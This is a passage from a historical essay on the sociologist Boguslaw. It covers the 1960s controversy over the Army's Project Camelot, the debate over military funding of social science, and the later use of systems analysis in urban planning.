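The university's sociology department eventually closed. Washington University's *Rallying point* describes how the university re-established it in 2015, with a focus on inequality. The closure was not unusual. The American Sociological Association's *Footnotes 1993*, an index to that year's newsletters, lists an article on why more sociology departments might soon close. It has no death notice or obituary for Boguslaw, but he may have died in another year.

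Boguslaw later wrote "Ethics and the Social Scientist", an essay in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot*, a collection edited by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz and published by MIT Press in 1967. The subject was close to Boguslaw's own experience, because Camelot was a plan for social scientists to work for the US Army.

### Project Camelot

Project Camelot began in 1964 at the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), an Army-funded research group at American University in Washington. That December, SORO sent a description of the project, reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile*, to scholars who might attend a four-week planning conference in Virginia the following August. SORO wanted to find out whether researchers could build a "general social systems model" to predict and influence political change in developing countries. The researchers would look for ways to measure how close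 a society was to internal war, and for actions a government could take to relieve the conditions behind it. They would also consider what kind of information system could support both tasks.

SORO expected the work to take three or four years and cost about $1.5 million a year. Hunt (2007) writes in *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* that no earlier social science project had matched its scope or funding. The researchers would probably concentrate on Latin America and open a field office there. According to the project description, the Army had a role in helping friendly governments deal with insurgents, and defense officials had recognized that they knew little about the social processes involved.

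The project collapsed over Chile before the main research started. *Project Camelot and Chile* includes a speech by Jorge Montes, a Communist member of the Chilean Chamber of Deputies, which is the paper's fullest account of events there. By Montes's account, Hugo Nuttini, a Chilean-born American, tried to recruit 20 to 25 Chilean scholars at $2,000 a month, using a text that made the project look like innocent research. But a European sociologist, probably the Norwegian Johan Galtung, who later contributed to Horowitz's book, had already turned down a post and shown colleagues the official document. Montes called the project espionage, as did Eduardo Hamuy, who directed a social research center at the University of Chile. The American ambassador apologized, and the Defense Department canceled Camelot in July 1965.

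Montes was a political opponent of the United States, and some of his charges went further than the evidence. In his speech, he listed Chile among the countries where Camelot was already under way, but the historian Ellen Herman writes in a 1998 essay that Chile was never one of its intended targets. Still, Montes quoted the project's aims from SORO's own document, and the Army's sponsorship was not in dispute.

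### The argument over military money

Gessler's *Project Camelot* (1995) lists the contents of the 1974 edition of Horowitz's book. Boguslaw's essay is one of five academic responses and appears between those of Kalman Silvert and Jessie Bernard, who held very different views. The essay's title does not show which side Boguslaw took.

Silvert, a specialist on Latin America, strongly criticized Camelot and worried about how American scholars behaved abroad. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Year After Camelot* describes the resentment they had caused in Chile. Many Chileans praised some of the Americans who came on grants, but complained that a visiting professor with a research project might never enter the classroom. Some called this academic imperialism. On this view, social scientists have obligations to the people they study as well as to their sponsors, and those who hide a sponsor's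 identity make work harder for later researchers.

Bernard, a sociologist, defended the people who took part. *The Minerva Controversy*, an article from the Social Science Research Council, recounts how she dismissed the charge that they had sold their souls to the military. She had no patience with people who imagined that universities had once been pure. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, went further, titling his essay "The Necessity for Social Scientists Doing Research for Governments".

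Others were more worried about the effect on research. The title of Herbert Blumer's essay refers to "threats from agency-determined research", which suggests that the threat arises when a government agency chooses the questions. Almond, whose views the SSRC article also covers, thought science could stay independent only if it had many sources of money outside government. Defense funding tended to bring restrictions on who could see and discuss the work, and he considered these incompatible with good science. This objection holds even if the sponsor's aims are good. It would apply to some extent to the air-defense research at RAND, even though that work did not study another country's citizens without telling them who was paying.

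Robert Nisbet, another sociologist in the collection, suggests in *Project Camelot and the Science of Man* that Camelot may have been the worst scientific project since King Canute and the tides. But he also reports that most members of the House subcommittee that examined the affair thought the behavioral sciences had too scattered and weak a role in the federal government. So the scandal did not turn them against using social science, and if anything they wanted the government to organize it better.

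The argument for taking part became stronger in one respect after 1965. Rohde, in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, writes that SORO's staff seemed close to winning more intellectual freedom at the start of 1965. By the end of the year, they faced more secrecy, tighter limits on their research designs and new rules that let the State Department intervene. Academic and military-funded researchers grew further apart in the late 1960s, and some of the work eventually passed to for-profit companies that were not accountable to academic social science. A scholar who refused Army money could avoid the work but not stop it, and had less chance of influencing it.

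Public criticism did not stop military-funded social science either. Herman describes similar projects in Brazil, Colombia and Peru that SORO sponsored with Defense Department money. Four years after the scandal, the department admitted that it had not ended any of its social science projects as a result. The Harvard Crimson's *The Cambridge Project* began with Camelot as a warning. It appeared while Harvard was still deciding whether to join another Pentagon-funded program, which was to develop computer methods in social science.

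### Camelot and the 1965 book

Boguslaw's position on Camelot may be uncertain, but the arguments in *The New Utopians* apply to it closely. Camelot's "general social systems model" is an example of his formalist approach, and a complete version would have to meet the book's three conditions for such a model.

The researchers could hardly have met these conditions for a whole country. Unlike an aircraft, which follows the laws of physics whether or not anyone is tracking it, people may change their behavior when they learn that a foreign army is studying them. This happened in Chile before there was any model to test. SORO's planners had created what the 1962 chapter called an emergent situation. They had planned the conference, the budget and the field office, but apparently not for a scholar who would refuse an invitation and pass on the document.

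In SORO's defense, its description proposed only to determine whether a model was feasible, so the researchers might have concluded that it was not. Some of their aims were also more modest than a complete model. A government could learn from a good study of land disputes even if it could not predict a revolution.

Boguslaw's argument about the designer's power is harder to answer. Camelot's planners had chosen to measure and prevent "internal war", and the project's description even suggests "insurgency prophylaxis" as a more accurate term than counterinsurgency, as if revolt were a disease. Suppose peasants occupy an estate because the courts have ignored their claim to the land. A researcher using Camelot's categories would record a higher potential for internal war. The government might respond by settling the claim or by sending police, and either could lower the score. The peasants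 would have had no say in whether the score measured the danger of revolt or, for example, the fairness of the courts.

A sociologist who accepted all this could still either refuse to work for the Army or agree to. One might refuse because the sponsor had already decided what the research was for, which was the most important question. Another might join to tell the sponsor what its model left out, much as Boguslaw had done in the 1962 chapter. But his experience at SDC would not have settled the question of consent that Camelot raised in Chile, because the Air Force crews at least knew who was training them and why.

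### Return to social planning

Boguslaw is credited with two later books, *Prologue to Sociology* (1977), with George Vickers, and *Systems Analysis and Social Planning* (1982). Judging by their titles, the first appears to be an introduction to sociology and the second a return to the subject of *The New Utopians*, which also had a later edition. It is not clear how far he revised his earlier argument in either book or the new edition, or whether he looked back on his years at SDC.

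Systems analysis in social policy had changed a good deal by 1982. In 1965, its critics were mostly judging promises. That September the federal government created the Department of Housing and Urban Development, whose first secretary, Robert Weaver, wanted a "whole new order of urban experts" to advise it. Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, describes how officials adopted planning methods from the Defense Department, including the systems analysis that RAND had developed to compare the costs and risks of military decisions. The officials hoped to treat American cities' troubles as technical problems that experts could solve one at a time.

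Jay Forrester, an engineer with a background in air defense, made one of the best-known attempts. He had led the work at MIT on the computer from which SAGE's machines descended. In 1968 MIT set up an Urban Systems Laboratory with money from the Ford Foundation, and Forrester, who became a member, built one of the first large computer models of a city. He used it to explore the effects of social policies and published the results as *Urban Dynamics* in 1969. Boguslaw had been concerned about this kind of move from weapons to society, and the approach was again formalist.

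Riots broke out in 164 American cities in 1967, and the one in Detroit that July was the deadliest of the decade. Wood argues that the laboratory's kind of expertise struggled for legitimacy in the early 1970s because the scale of the turmoil overwhelmed it. It also struggled partly because its methods promised to take politics out of political decisions. The programs improved conditions for poor people for a time but did not address the unequal distribution of power and resources.

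This history supports Boguslaw's doubts about complete models, but it supports his argument about designers' power less clearly. If the experts could not manage the cities, they had less control over people's lives than a reader of the book might fear. Failed plans can still do harm, though. Postwar urban renewal projects had destroyed neighborhoods, and by the mid-1960s many people thought the projects had contributed to the decline of the cities.

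### His place in later scholarship

Boguslaw's two main contributions have had somewhat separate readerships. In the mid-1980s, military researchers studying teamwork were still using his and Porter's distinction between established and emergent situations, as the Army reviews by Nieva and colleagues and by Dyer show. *The New Utopians* had a more varied audience, and writers in the 1970s and 1980s cited it alongside work on the ethics of research and popular management books such as *In Search of Excellence* (1982).

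Boguslaw's argument applies to computers of any size, though a later reader could easily take the book as a criticism of one generation of machines. A person filling in a form on a home computer can still choose only from the answers that someone else has provided. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computers and office work, describes a popular account in which large computers served armies and bureaucracies until small ones gave power to individuals. If this account were right, Boguslaw's warning about designers would have lost much of its force once people had their own computers. Mamo distrusts it, partly because companies and governments have come to shape so much of what people do on the internet.
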